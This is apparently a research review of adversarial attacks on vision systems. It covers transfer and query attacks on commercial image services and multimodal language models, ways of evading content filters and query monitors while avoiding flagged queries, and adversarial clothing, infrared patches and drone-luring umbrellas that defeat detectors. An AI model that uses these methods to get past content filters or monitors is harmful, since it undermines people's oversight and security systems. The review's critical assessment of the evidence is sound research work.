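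How much secrecy protects a model also depends heavily on how good the attacker's method is. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the single-step method was weak on its own surrogate but transferred better than the repeated version, so an experiment that uses only the single-step method will tend to find a small gap between insiders and outsiders. The gap they found between ResNet-50 and ViT was 92 points with repeated steps and 9 points with OPS, which is close to RAND's figure.

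The attacker in RAND's experiment could edit every pixel of the image file. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic in war, because an attacker with that much access to the enemy's network could do more damage in other ways. They warn that the numbers will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on its own models.

### Transfer to commercial services

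Commercial services are a harder test because outsiders don't know their architecture, training data or image processing. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google with 180 combinations of surrogate model, data and attack algorithm. On average the attacks performed poorly, and no surrogate architecture was best in every case. Single-step attacks again transferred better than multi-step ones.

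Better methods raised success rates within a few years. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes targeted attacks on the services of Google, Microsoft and Baidu, counting an attack as successful if the service returned the target label or a close equivalent. The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 91.7% of the time with several surrogates. As a check, the researchers sent unaltered images to Baidu's service, which never returned the target labels.

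The newest targets are large vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them in text. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same attack succeeded between 22% and 54% of the time on six newer commercial models. Differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the drop, but an attack may well be less reliable on newer models than on those from a year earlier.

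Jia and colleagues' own method did better. They altered 1,000 photographs, again by at most 16 steps per pixel value, until five public image models represented each one much like a chosen target picture. They then had each commercial model describe the altered photograph and the target picture, and used a language model to judge whether the two descriptions had the same subject. In August 2026, the attack succeeded an average of 66.7% of the time against five recent models, with rates from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two older methods succeeded less than 1% of the time in the main comparison under the same scoring, so lenient scoring alone does not explain the higher rates.

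These attacks needed several surrogates and elaborate optimisation. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that direct transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the public ones, so it uses several surrogates and varied copies of the image. All of these results also concern image files. *STROKE* (2026), which covers a small part of a picture with simple shapes, reports a 99% success rate on files but 46% on photographs of the altered pictures, taken straight on from 20 centimetres away.

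### Why public models make transfer more likely

Most developers of vision systems start from a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on millions of images and published, and adapt it to their own task. An attacker can download the same backbone.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested what this gives away. They adapted 21 public backbones in different ways to four collections of images, which produced 352 models, and made about 20,000 comparisons between pairs of surrogate and target. They also tried an attack that uses only the backbone B and ignores whatever the developer has added. It changes the image x into x̃ so as to maximise

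1 − cos(B(x), B(x̃))

Here B(x) is the list of numbers the backbone uses to represent the image, and the cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. The attack makes the representation as different from the original as it can, so the layers on top receive one that no longer matches the image. This requires no labels or knowledge of the target's task.

This attack came close to white-box performance. On average, it worked at least as well as an attack by someone who knew every detail of the target's training but didn't have its weights. Arakelyan and colleagues also say that it beat a strong query attack, but they limited the query attack to ten queries per image, and they say such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000.

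Surrogates worked much less well when the developer had retrained all of the backbone's weights instead of only adding new layers on top. They also worked less well on specialised image collections, such as pet breeds and flower species, but the backbone attack remained effective in both cases.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied mismatches more generally. They collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and trained 72 networks with three architectures and different proportions of the two classes. A difference in architecture weakened the attacks most, and many then almost failed. In those cases, crude alterations that need no surrogate, such as noise or a black square, often did better than computed ones. The attacks transferred best to the least accurate networks. It was also easier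 to disguise a member of the rarer class as a member of the common one than the reverse. This may be a problem for systems that look for something rare, though the experiment covered only classifiers with two labels.

A model can be vulnerable even if the attacker has no access to its training data. *NAT* (2025) describes an attack on networks that distinguish between similar things, such as models of aircraft, by an attacker who trained on different data. The networks' average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 40.9% when the attacker had one try per image, and to 12.4% when the attacker had 40 tries and could check the result of each.

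### Using the target's answers

A query attack needs no surrogate. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from outside. They raise one pixel value slightly, submit the image, lower the value, submit it again and compare the scores. For a 224 by 224 colour image this would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many pixels at once. If u is a random pattern, h a small number and s the score of the correct class, then

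(s(x + h·u) − s(x − h·u)) / 2h

is the slope of the score in the direction u. Averaging many such patterns, each multiplied by its slope, gives a rough gradient. Other methods do without one. They propose a random change, keep it if the score of the correct class falls, and otherwise discard it.

Many services return only a label, which stays the same under most small changes. Attacks on such services start with a picture that the target already labels wrongly. The attacker blends it with the original picture and looks for the point at which the label changes. Each query halves the range in which this point can lie, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then tests small random changes around that point to learn which way the boundary between the labels runs, moves along the boundary towards the original, and repeats these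 steps. The picture looks more like the original with each round but keeps its wrong label.

Such a search needs many queries, and *STROKE* allows up to 10,000 per image. The content of the queries may matter more than their number. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a filter for forbidden content reacts whenever it detects such content, for example by suspending the account. A search along the boundary repeatedly submits images that the filter flags. Their redesigned attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, although some needed far more queries in total. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, go further and assign each kind of query its own penalty, so that the search stays mostly on the side of the boundary that the filter doesn't flag. *Taking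 off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Operators can also try to detect an attacker's search, since it consists of long runs of nearly identical images. But ordinary users send such runs too, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that these monitors may flag a harmless series of stills from a surveillance camera. They may also miss real attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a label-only attack that varies its queries at random, and Blacklight, a well-known monitor, detected none of its attempts.

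Query attacks suit online services. People being watched by a surveillance drone cannot see its scores, and someone testing a disguise by walking past a police camera would have to do so thousands of times. At best they would see an occasional reaction, such as a gate that stays shut. But an attacker who can buy the same product or capture a working unit can query it as often as they like with nobody watching.

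### How far secrecy protects

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *PubDef* that hiding a model's weights is inadequate protection on its own. They attacked image classifiers using 11 algorithms and 24 public models as surrogates, and counted only the most damaging combination. The accuracy of an undefended classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 80% to 0%. This is a worst case, because a real outsider would not know in advance which combination would work best.

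Sitawarin and colleagues then trained a classifier to resist attacks computed on a few of the public models. Its accuracy was about 62% under the worst of the attacks, compared with 36% for the best classifier with ordinary adversarial training. It lost only about 2 points on unaltered images. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the weights or the training data, can't train a surrogate and can't send many queries. The defence therefore depends partly on secrecy, and a well-funded opponent could still train a surrogate.

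A military system built on private data and unusual sensors should be harder to imitate than a photo service, but an attacker may still find relevant public data, such as radar images of military vehicles. *SAIPAS* (2025), which presents a method for arranging metal reflectors to mislead radar-based recognition, relies on MSTAR, a public collection that US military research agencies made in the 1990s. MSTAR covers ten types of vehicle from many angles, but all the images of a given type show the same scene. A surrogate trained on it may have little in common with a system trained on recent radar images of real terrain. Zhang and colleagues also note that little public radar data shows vehicles in wider surroundings.

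For infrared cameras, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a pattern designed on one collection of images also worked on four others, which differed in scenes and sensors. With CLIP, a public image model from OpenAI, the average success rate was above 95% whichever collection the attacker started from. Other models gave weaker results. The test varied the data and not the model, so it shows that keeping infrared images private does little to protect a developer who builds on CLIP. It does not show how well the pattern would work on a model the attacker has never seen.

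None of these experiments attacked a military or police system in use, so it is unknown how much denying outsiders access protects such systems. The evidence suggests that it protects them by leaving attackers uncertain, because an outsider can often find an attack that works on many models but can't test it on the target. A spammer can tolerate an attack that fails one time in three, but someone hiding from a weapon may decide not to rely on it. The operator still can't consider a system secure if an outsider can fool it two times in three.

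Secrecy can also be lost, and restoring it can reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested a scheme in which the operator splits the training data into three parts, trains a separate model on each, and switches to a fresh one if an attacker steals the model in use. Each model had less data to learn from, and when attacked by an outsider who had neither the data nor the architecture, the models were 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. Secretly shuffling the pixels of every image before classification made attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. Zhang and colleagues still advise keeping parameters and training data secret, as long as the burden is proportionate to the modest advantage this denies the attacker.

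## Patterns on clothing and objects that hide people from cameras

Someone walking past a camera can change what they wear or carry, but not the recorded image itself. The light, the lens and the person's movements all affect the pixel values, so a pattern can lose much of its effect when photographed, as the gap between image files and photographs in the *STROKE* experiment showed. Researchers now design patterns to withstand these conditions, and the best of them hide people from a known detector in most images taken within about eight metres. There is much less evidence that they work at the distances from which military drones film.

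### What changes when the attacker controls the scene

The first difficulty is distance. In a simple model of a camera, an object of size s at distance d covers

p = f · s / d

pixels, where f is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. If f is 1,000, a printed square 2.5 centimetres wide covers about 8 pixels at 3 metres, 2.5 pixels at 10 metres and less than one at 30 metres. By then each pixel records a blend of neighbouring squares, and the fine detail of the pattern is gone. A person 1.7 metres tall still covers 57 pixels from head to foot, which may be enough for a detector. Many detectors also shrink the image before they process it, which removes more detail.

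A flat pattern on someone's chest also appears half as wide when they turn by 60 degrees, and it disappears when they turn their back. Cloth folds differently with every step. Sunlight, shade and the camera's automatic colour correction all shift the colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour a computer can calculate. But the limit ε no longer applies, so the pattern can be bright and large.

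Thermal cameras record heat radiation, so a pattern in ordinary ink hardly appears in their images. Attackers have to use materials that insulate the body or give off less radiation than skin and cloth. The pattern has few shades, and its contrast depends on the weather.

### Optimising for many views at once

The usual remedy is to design the pattern for a large number of simulated views. Anish Athalye and colleagues made this method well known in 2018 with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. They called it "expectation over transformation". In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

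E[ ℓ( f( x ⊕ t(p) ) ) ]

Here x is a background scene and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. The symbol ⊕ means placing the transformed pattern in the scene, f is the detector, and ℓ measures how strongly the detector still reports a person. E is the average over many random scenes and transformations. The attacker estimates this average from a batch of simulated images, uses its gradient to adjust the pattern, and repeats with a new batch.

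Suppose a detector reports a person whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and an attacker tests two patterns from four angles. The first pattern produces the lowest single score, 0.05 from the front, but it scores 0.9 from the other three angles. Its average is 0.69, and it hides the wearer only from the front. The second scores 0.4 from every angle, so it hides the wearer from all four. A low average doesn't guarantee that a pattern works from every angle, which matters because the wearer can't choose the camera's angle. A third pattern with scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 would average 0.26 and still fail from one angle.

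Attacks on detectors usually combine several aims. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

L = λ₁ L_confidence + λ₂ L_box + λ₃ L_overlap + λ₄ L_appearance

The first term is the detector's average confidence in its "person" boxes. The second is large when confident boxes coincide with the person's true position. A detector normally finds several overlapping boxes for one person and keeps only the best, and the third term penalises overlaps among the most confident boxes to disrupt this step. The last term keeps the pattern printable by discouraging extreme brightness and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, since printers and cameras blur these. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

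The attack became weaker when Yan and colleagues removed any of the first three terms. Their explanation is that a detector's parts can compensate for each other. For example, if an attack only lowers the detector's confidence, the detector may still locate the person accurately, and a later step can recover the detection.

Clothing needs a further step because a shirt isn't flat. Recent methods wrap the pattern around a digital model of a dressed person, turn the model to random angles and place it in photographs of streets. Every stage is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how changing the colour of each piece of cloth would affect the detector's score.

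### From printed photographs to whole outfits

In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. Images made with the single-step method kept their effect more often than those made with repeated steps, and they also transfer better between models.

These prints were still altered photographs, with a small change to every pixel. In the same year, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues confined the change to wearable printed spectacle frames, which Vassilev and colleagues mention as an attack on face recognition. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues made colourful patches that changed a classifier's answer when someone placed them in a scene. Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé adapted patches to person detectors in 2019. They optimised a patch to lower the detector's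 confidence that anyone was there, and printed it on cardboard for a person to hold in front of their body.

A cardboard patch works only when it faces the camera. Researchers therefore began printing patterns on T-shirts and simulating the folds, then covered whole outfits with repeating textures, and later made these textures resemble ordinary camouflage. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these designs on the same simulated person against YOLOv5, a widely used detector. It tested several patches both at their original size and repeated over all the clothing.

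| Pattern | Missed by YOLOv5 at original size | Missed when repeated over the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Random, unoptimised camouflage produced a miss rate of 12.8%, so the 2019 patch at its original size was no better than a random design in this test. Covering more of the body made a larger difference than most improvements to the pattern.

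Wang and colleagues built camouflage from small tiles, using an optimisation to choose the shapes on each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. It hid the simulated person in 97.5% of images. The best of the repeated patches did almost as well, but repeated patches are conspicuous. An earlier texture that also resembled camouflage reached 73.6%. The main advance is therefore that the clothing can look more ordinary without losing its effect.

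### How the effect fades with distance

Miss rates at long range can flatter a pattern, because detectors overlook distant people whatever they are wearing. If a is the miss rate with the pattern and b is the miss rate with comparable clothing that nobody optimised, the share of detections that the pattern removes is

1 − (1 − a) / (1 − b)

The rates that Wang and colleagues report for simulated images give the following results, with random camouflage as the comparison.

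| Distance | Missed in tile camouflage | Missed in random camouflage | Share of detections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 95% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 93% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 90% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 60% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 42% |

The headline rate falls by about a third between 3 and 9 metres, while the share of detections removed falls by more than half. These distances depend on the lens and on the size to which the software shrinks the image, here 416 by 416 pixels. With a longer lens, the same results would occur at greater distances.

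### Results with real people

The patterns usually work less often on real cameras than in simulations. The table below lists tests from 2026 in which people wore the patterns. In most of them, the researchers designed the pattern with full knowledge of the detector.

| Pattern | Detector | Setting | People filmed | Missed with the pattern | Missed in ordinary clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
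| Tile camouflage | Not stated | Indoors and outdoors | Not stated | Over 90% at most angles | Almost never |
| Transferable patch | Not stated | 0.5 to 1.5 m | Not stated | Shown only in a chart | Almost never |
| Thermal clothing | YOLOv9 | Indoors, 3 to 7 m | 8 | 80% | 7% |
| Thermal clothing | YOLOv9 | Outdoors, 3 to 7 m | 8 | 77% | 8% |
| Visible and thermal clothing | Five detectors | Indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 m | 5 | 61% to 79% | 9% to 20% |
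| Infrared foil patch | YOLOv5 | Indoors, 2 to 8 m | Not stated | 94% | About 1% |
| Infrared foil patch | YOLOv5 | Countryside | Not stated | 82% | Not stated |
| Infrared foil patch | YOLOv5 | City | Not stated | 53% | Not stated |

The transferable patch by Yan and colleagues is a printed square 24 centimetres wide. In edited images of pedestrians, it reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy that reflects both missed people and false alarms, from 100% to below 45%. This held for every pairing of the detector used to design the patch with the detector under attack. The physical test is much weaker evidence. It had 20 trials for each combination of three distances and three angles, and the longest distance was 1.5 metres. The paper describes this as far range for surveillance, but few surveillance cameras film people from so close.

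*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports the best-documented test. Eight volunteers turned on the spot in front of a thermal camera, wearing an ordinary coat, a coat with insulating pieces placed at random, or one with the pieces in optimised positions. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, a third for each type of coat. The random arrangement hid people in 27% of images indoors and 23% outdoors. The material alone therefore explains some of the effect, but most of it comes from the optimised placement.

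The coat's success rate was between 74% and 79% in fog, on a hillside and by a river. After five hours of wear, the rate fell from 83% to 78%. It fell by about 20 percentage points when wearers crossed their arms over the pattern. Above about 30 degrees Celsius, the insulating pieces were nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern faded. The success rate also fell quickly beyond 8 metres.

Not knowing the detector reduced evasion more than fog did. The coat designed for YOLOv9 evaded the closely related YOLOv8 in 50% of images, but evaded DINO, a transformer-based detector, in only 19%. A second coat, designed using several detectors, raised these rates to 68% and 57%. Someone who doesn't know which detector they face should expect to be detected in about a third or more of the images, even at close range.

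Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks limited to one sensor would probably fail against several, since a printed patch cannot fool radar. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested clothing designed to evade detectors that combine visible and thermal images. It has printed colours for the visible camera and thin metal film for the thermal one, in separate places so that neither spoils the other's pattern. In simulation, the clothing succeeded 99.6% of the time on average. In tests with five volunteers and 116 videos, it succeeded between 61% and 79% of the time, depending on the detector.

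Part of the adversarial clothing's apparent success in the real test came from the scenes, since the detectors missed people in plain clothing up to 20% of the time on location, compared with less than 1% in the simulation. For the detector with the highest miss rate, the adversarial clothing prevented about 75% of the detections that would have occurred with plain clothing. This still shows that adding a thermal camera doesn't reliably defeat such clothing, though the result doesn't extend to radar.

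Results vary most for the infrared patch. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the same foil pattern worked much better in front of vegetation than in front of buildings. Patterns designed for each background did better, succeeding 91% of the time in the countryside and 80% in the city, but the countryside pattern succeeded only 31% of the time when worn in the city. The researchers then built a panel of 24 electrically controlled elements that could switch between patterns. With the right pattern for the background, the panel reached 82% in the countryside and 56% in the city, both below the abstract's figure of up to 91.55%.

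Chen and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology and present the patch as a way to help military equipment survive on the battlefield. Some of the researchers who developed the tile camouflage belong to the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Some military institutions evidently consider the approach worth developing, but testing it on a walking person at 8 metres is very different from testing it on a battlefield.

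These rates also depend on the confidence threshold for counting a detection. The thermal-clothing study counted a detection only if the detector's confidence exceeded 0.7, and the success rate rose with the threshold. The study of visible and thermal clothing used 0.6, and the infrared patch study used 0.3. At a lower threshold, the detectors would have found some of the people these tests count as hidden.

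### Umbrellas that draw in tracking drones

A pattern can also mislead a camera without hiding anyone. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026) describes an attack on drones that automatically follow a chosen person. The researchers say US police departments already use such drones to follow people.

The operator marks the person in one image. In each new image, the software draws a box around the region that best matches this person. The drone flies so that the box stays in the centre and keeps its original size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone moves closer until the box returns to that size.

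The attack exploits this rule. The person opens a printed umbrella and points it at the drone, and the pattern causes the tracker to draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the person has size S, the part has size s, and the drone starts at distance d₀, the original box has a size of f · S/d₀ pixels and the new one f · s/d. The drone stops approaching when these are equal, so its final distance is

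d = d₀ · s / S

If the box covers a region a quarter as tall as the person, a drone that starts 12 metres away comes within 3 metres. The attacker might then catch it with a net or knock it down. Xie and colleagues designed patterns to bring the drone closer still by shrinking the tracked region further as the drone approaches and its camera resolves finer detail.

Patterns designed with full knowledge of the tracker brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, while patterns without the shrinking design never did. However, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, rather than flying it, until the box had regained its original size. The paper also reports 100% success in bringing the drone within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun, but trials started at distances from 6 to 12 metres, so in some the drone was already in range.

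The tests on three commercial drones are more informative because the drones flew autonomously and the researchers had no access to their software. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 60% |
| HoverAir | About 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 80% |

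Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. The researchers had optimised its pattern on MixFormer, a public transformer-based tracker, and the pattern happened to resemble a standing person. The other printed umbrellas failed, so an open umbrella alone does not explain the result.

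The successful design lacked the shrinking feature. In tests on public trackers, the shrinking patterns worked better than the simpler ones on the model they were designed for but worse on other models, where they scored an average of 4.0% compared with 13.1%. The shrinking patterns are therefore the stronger attack when the attacker knows which tracking model a drone uses, and the simpler ones have a better chance when the attacker doesn't.

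Xie and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in the United States about the umbrellas. About 79% saw nothing abnormal in someone using an umbrella on a dry day, and 5.9% found the pattern suspicious. A drone pilot would have more reason to be suspicious, and could see the person on the screen and take over the controls. The attack is also a poor defence against a drone that carries explosives, because it brings the drone closer.

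### RAND's drone trial

The consumer drones in these tests flew within 12 metres of the target. Zhang and colleagues at RAND filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) and concluded that these kinds of patterns pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

The researchers tried to hide a Jeep rather than a person. They drove it through desert and dense vegetation with one or more printed patches attached, and placed other patches on the ground along the route, while a drone filmed from above. They had trained three detectors on different collections of aerial and satellite images. They designed the patches with full knowledge of these detectors and allowed for changes of scale, both of which favored the attacker.

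When the researchers added the patches to image files, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. In physical tests, the patches still disrupted detection at low altitude. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they caused a detector to report the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera no longer resolved the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working.

The trial has weaknesses. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The report gives no success rates for the physical patches at each altitude. The patches also covered only part of the vehicle. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, repeating a pattern over the whole surface made it much more effective.

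Zhang and colleagues extrapolate that an attacker might need patches the size of football fields to deceive a military aircraft far away. This follows if the camera stays the same, but military aircraft carry more powerful lenses, which magnify the patch as much as they magnify the Jeep. The number of pixels the pattern covers limits the attack, and distance matters only because it affects that number. The operator still has an advantage, because a detector may recognise a vehicle in an image too small to show the pattern on its roof clearly, and the attacker can't prevent the operator from using such images.

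Their second argument concerns time. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, the single images that make up a video. The detector then finds it in one frame out of 100 on average. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last

100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds

so the detector would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for good software to track the vehicle's route.

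As they note, the estimate assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. In real video, misses come in runs. A simple model of this keeps each result for a fixed time and then draws a new one, again with a 99% chance of a miss.

| How long each result lasts | Average time between detections | Chance of 10 seconds unseen | Chance of a minute unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% | Under 0.01% |
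| 10 frames | 33 seconds | 74% | 16% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 90% | 55% |
| 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 98% | 89% |

The detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames in every row. But if each result lasts a second, the vehicle has a better than even chance of crossing a minute of video unseen, while under RAND's assumption it has almost no chance. How long a result actually lasts depends on how fast the vehicle turns, how the light changes and how the camera moves. The clothing studies do not show this duration, because they report only the share of images in which a person went undetected. *VFACamou* (2026), an outdoor test of printed textures, likewise counts each frame of a video separately. A success rate of 80% could mean that the detector finds the wearer briefly every few frames, or for a long stretch whenever the wearer turns sideways.

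Related frames also have a disadvantage for the attacker. When the pattern fails, it fails for a second or more, and 30 consecutive detections are harder to dismiss as a glitch than one. A system that raises an alarm only after several consecutive detections would ignore most of the isolated detections in the first row of the table but respond to the longer runs in the third.

The more serious problem for the attacker is that 99% is optimistic. The thermal coat hid its wearers in about 80% of images indoors. Even if each result lasted a full second, a detector would find such a person after five seconds on average, and the chance of staying unseen for ten seconds would be 11%. RAND overstates how quickly a near-perfect pattern would fail, but its conclusion holds for the success rates most researchers have measured on real people. A pattern may still be good enough for someone who crosses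 a camera's view in two or three seconds.

### Who took part in the tests

Success rates also depend on who wears the pattern. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on patches, caps, T-shirts and spectacles, most of them covered in the press. Six of the papers tested their designs on 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 people, and the seventh did not report the number of participants. Three people wore the spectacles of Sharif and colleagues.

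The participants were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Four of the seven papers gave no information about age, sex or race, and tests of clothing rarely varied the wearer's height or weight. This matters because a pattern hangs differently on a broad person than on a slim one, and infrared light from a cap may reflect differently off different skin. None of the papers discussed how the researchers obtained consent. Albert and colleagues also criticise Thys and colleagues for drawing conclusions about security systems from a physical test whose participants and controls they hardly described.

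Advocates who wanted to use such designs in dangerous situations had approached several of the critics. The press called one design an "invisibility cloak", but it had been physically tested on only one person. Someone who relies on it to avoid arrest could be arrested if it doesn't work on them.

Some recent studies do better. The thermal-clothing study had eight volunteers and approval from an ethics committee at Tsinghua University, and Zhu and colleagues had five volunteers and similar approval. Both studies compared optimised clothing with ordinary and random designs, and filmed people from all sides. Xie and colleagues consulted their university's ethics board and, before publication, reported the vulnerabilities to the drones' manufacturers.

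The number of people tested has hardly changed, however. The two clothing studies used five and eight volunteers, which is within the range that Albert and colleagues criticised in 2020, and neither describes the volunteers' build in its account of the tests. The papers on tile camouflage, the transferable patch and the infrared patch do not report how many people were filmed in their tests. If a coat fits one volunteer badly, it will fail in hundreds of images for the same reason, so 6,000 images of eight people can cover many angles and distances without showing much about how well the coat would work on someone else.

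## How much skill evasion takes

The volunteers in the clothing tests needed no knowledge of machine learning to hide from a detector. They only had to put on a coat, because specialists had already chosen a detector, written the software, computed the pattern and cut the material. The skill a person needs to evade a detector therefore depends on how much of this work they have to do themselves.

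### Four different tasks

Devising a method means finding a new way to cause model errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the fast gradient sign method. Running existing code means using a published method against a particular model. Applying a finished pattern means wearing, sticking on or drawing something that someone else has computed. Improvising a disguise means avoiding recognition without any computation, for example by walking under a cardboard box.

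| Task | What it takes | What other people can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Devising a method | Research experience in machine learning | The method, once someone publishes it |
| Running existing code | Programming, a graphics processor, and a copy of the target model or a surrogate | The resulting pattern, against models it works on |
| Applying a finished pattern | Enough care to copy, print or wear it correctly | Nothing, since each person has to do this themselves |
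| Improvising a disguise | Simple materials and some idea of what the system can recognise | The trick, by word of mouth |

A low-skill adversary is someone who can apply a pattern or a disguise but could not design an attack algorithm. Such a person can use a pattern that a programmer made with a researcher's published method, so one specialist's work can serve thousands of people. But a pattern computed on one model often fails on another, and the people who share it may not know which model they face. The system's operator can also download the pattern and train the model on it.

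### Copying marks with a pen

In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested how little skill a person needs to apply an adversarial pattern. Their patterns, which they call adversarial tags after graffiti tags, consist of a few straight black lines that anyone can draw with a marker pen.

A program worked out where to put the lines. Every 100 steps, it added ten random lines to the picture and calculated how sensitive the loss was to moving each line's end points. It kept the lines with the highest sensitivity, and the number it kept rose by one each round up to a fixed maximum. It also used the gradient to shift the lines into better positions. The target was a small YOLO classifier, which gives a whole picture one label, and the researchers had full access to it.

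In tests on 500 photographs from ImageNet, software drew lines directly onto the image files. One line changed the label in 15.2% of cases, four lines in 54.8%, nine in 81.8% and twelve in 87.8%.

People draw less accurately, so the researchers also computed error-tolerant lines. The program looked for end points l that maximise

Σᵢ₌₁⁴ L( x ⊕ draw(l + uᵢ), y )

Here x is the picture, y is the label the classifier first gave it, and L is the loss. Each uᵢ is a random shift of the lines' end points by up to 2.5% of the picture's width or height in either direction, or 2.5 millimetres on a print 10 centimetres wide. The drawing step also erases a random quarter of the ink to imitate a poor pen or scanner. The lines therefore have to work in four imperfectly drawn versions at once. Designing a clothing pattern for many simulated views uses the same idea.

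Four volunteers, whom the researchers had not selected for drawing ability, then copied lines by eye onto printed pictures. Each did four sets of 20 pictures, which gave 320 drawings. The researchers scanned the drawings and ran them through the same classifier. The table shows the results for untargeted attacks. The counts are the smallest that fit all the published percentages.

| Type of line | Number of lines | Label changed | Same wrong label as in the computed version | Drawings counted |
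|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-tolerant | 3 to 7 | 100% | 50.0% | 8 |
| Error-tolerant | 8 to 12 | 68.4% | 15.8% | 19 |
| Error-tolerant | All | 77.8% | 25.9% | 27 |
| Ordinary | 3 to 7 | 62.5% | 0% | 16 |
| Ordinary | 8 to 12 | 34.8% | 13.0% | 23 |
| Ordinary | All | 46.2% | 7.7% | 39 |

Error-tolerant lines survived copying much better than ordinary ones. Adding more lines helped when software drew them but hurt when people did, probably because people struggle to place many lines accurately.

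These percentages exclude the 34.1% of unaltered pictures whose label from the classifier changed after printing and scanning alone, as well as pictures on which the computed lines had not worked in the first place. This is a fair way to measure copying, but it leaves about 27 of the 80 drawings with error-tolerant lines. Even if those drawings were independent, 21 successes in 27 would be compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 90%, and the drawings came from only four people who copied the same pictures.

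The volunteers did not copy any randomly placed lines for comparison, so some of the effect may come simply from thick black strokes across a picture. It can't all come from that, because the error-tolerant lines fooled the classifier more often than the ordinary ones. The classifier also chooses among 1,000 labels, many of them for similar things. In the published examples, it mistook a tree frog for a chameleon and a cockatoo for an albatross, which are much smaller mistakes than failing to detect a person.

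Targeted attacks mostly failed, both on the computer and on paper. Black lines alone give the program few ways to steer the classifier towards a particular label, and the lines that did so stopped working after small changes. An untrained person copying the lines might therefore stop the classifier from recognising an object, but is unlikely to get the object classified as something specific.

In a test with a real object, four students without artistic training copied a design in black tape around a paper cup, leaving the cup itself untouched. Without the tape, the classifier labelled the cup a beer glass with 87% confidence. With the tape, it gave labels such as "bucket" and "paintbrush" every time, even though the students had made visible mistakes. The test covered only one cup in a controlled setting, but the attack worked without an exact copy of the design.

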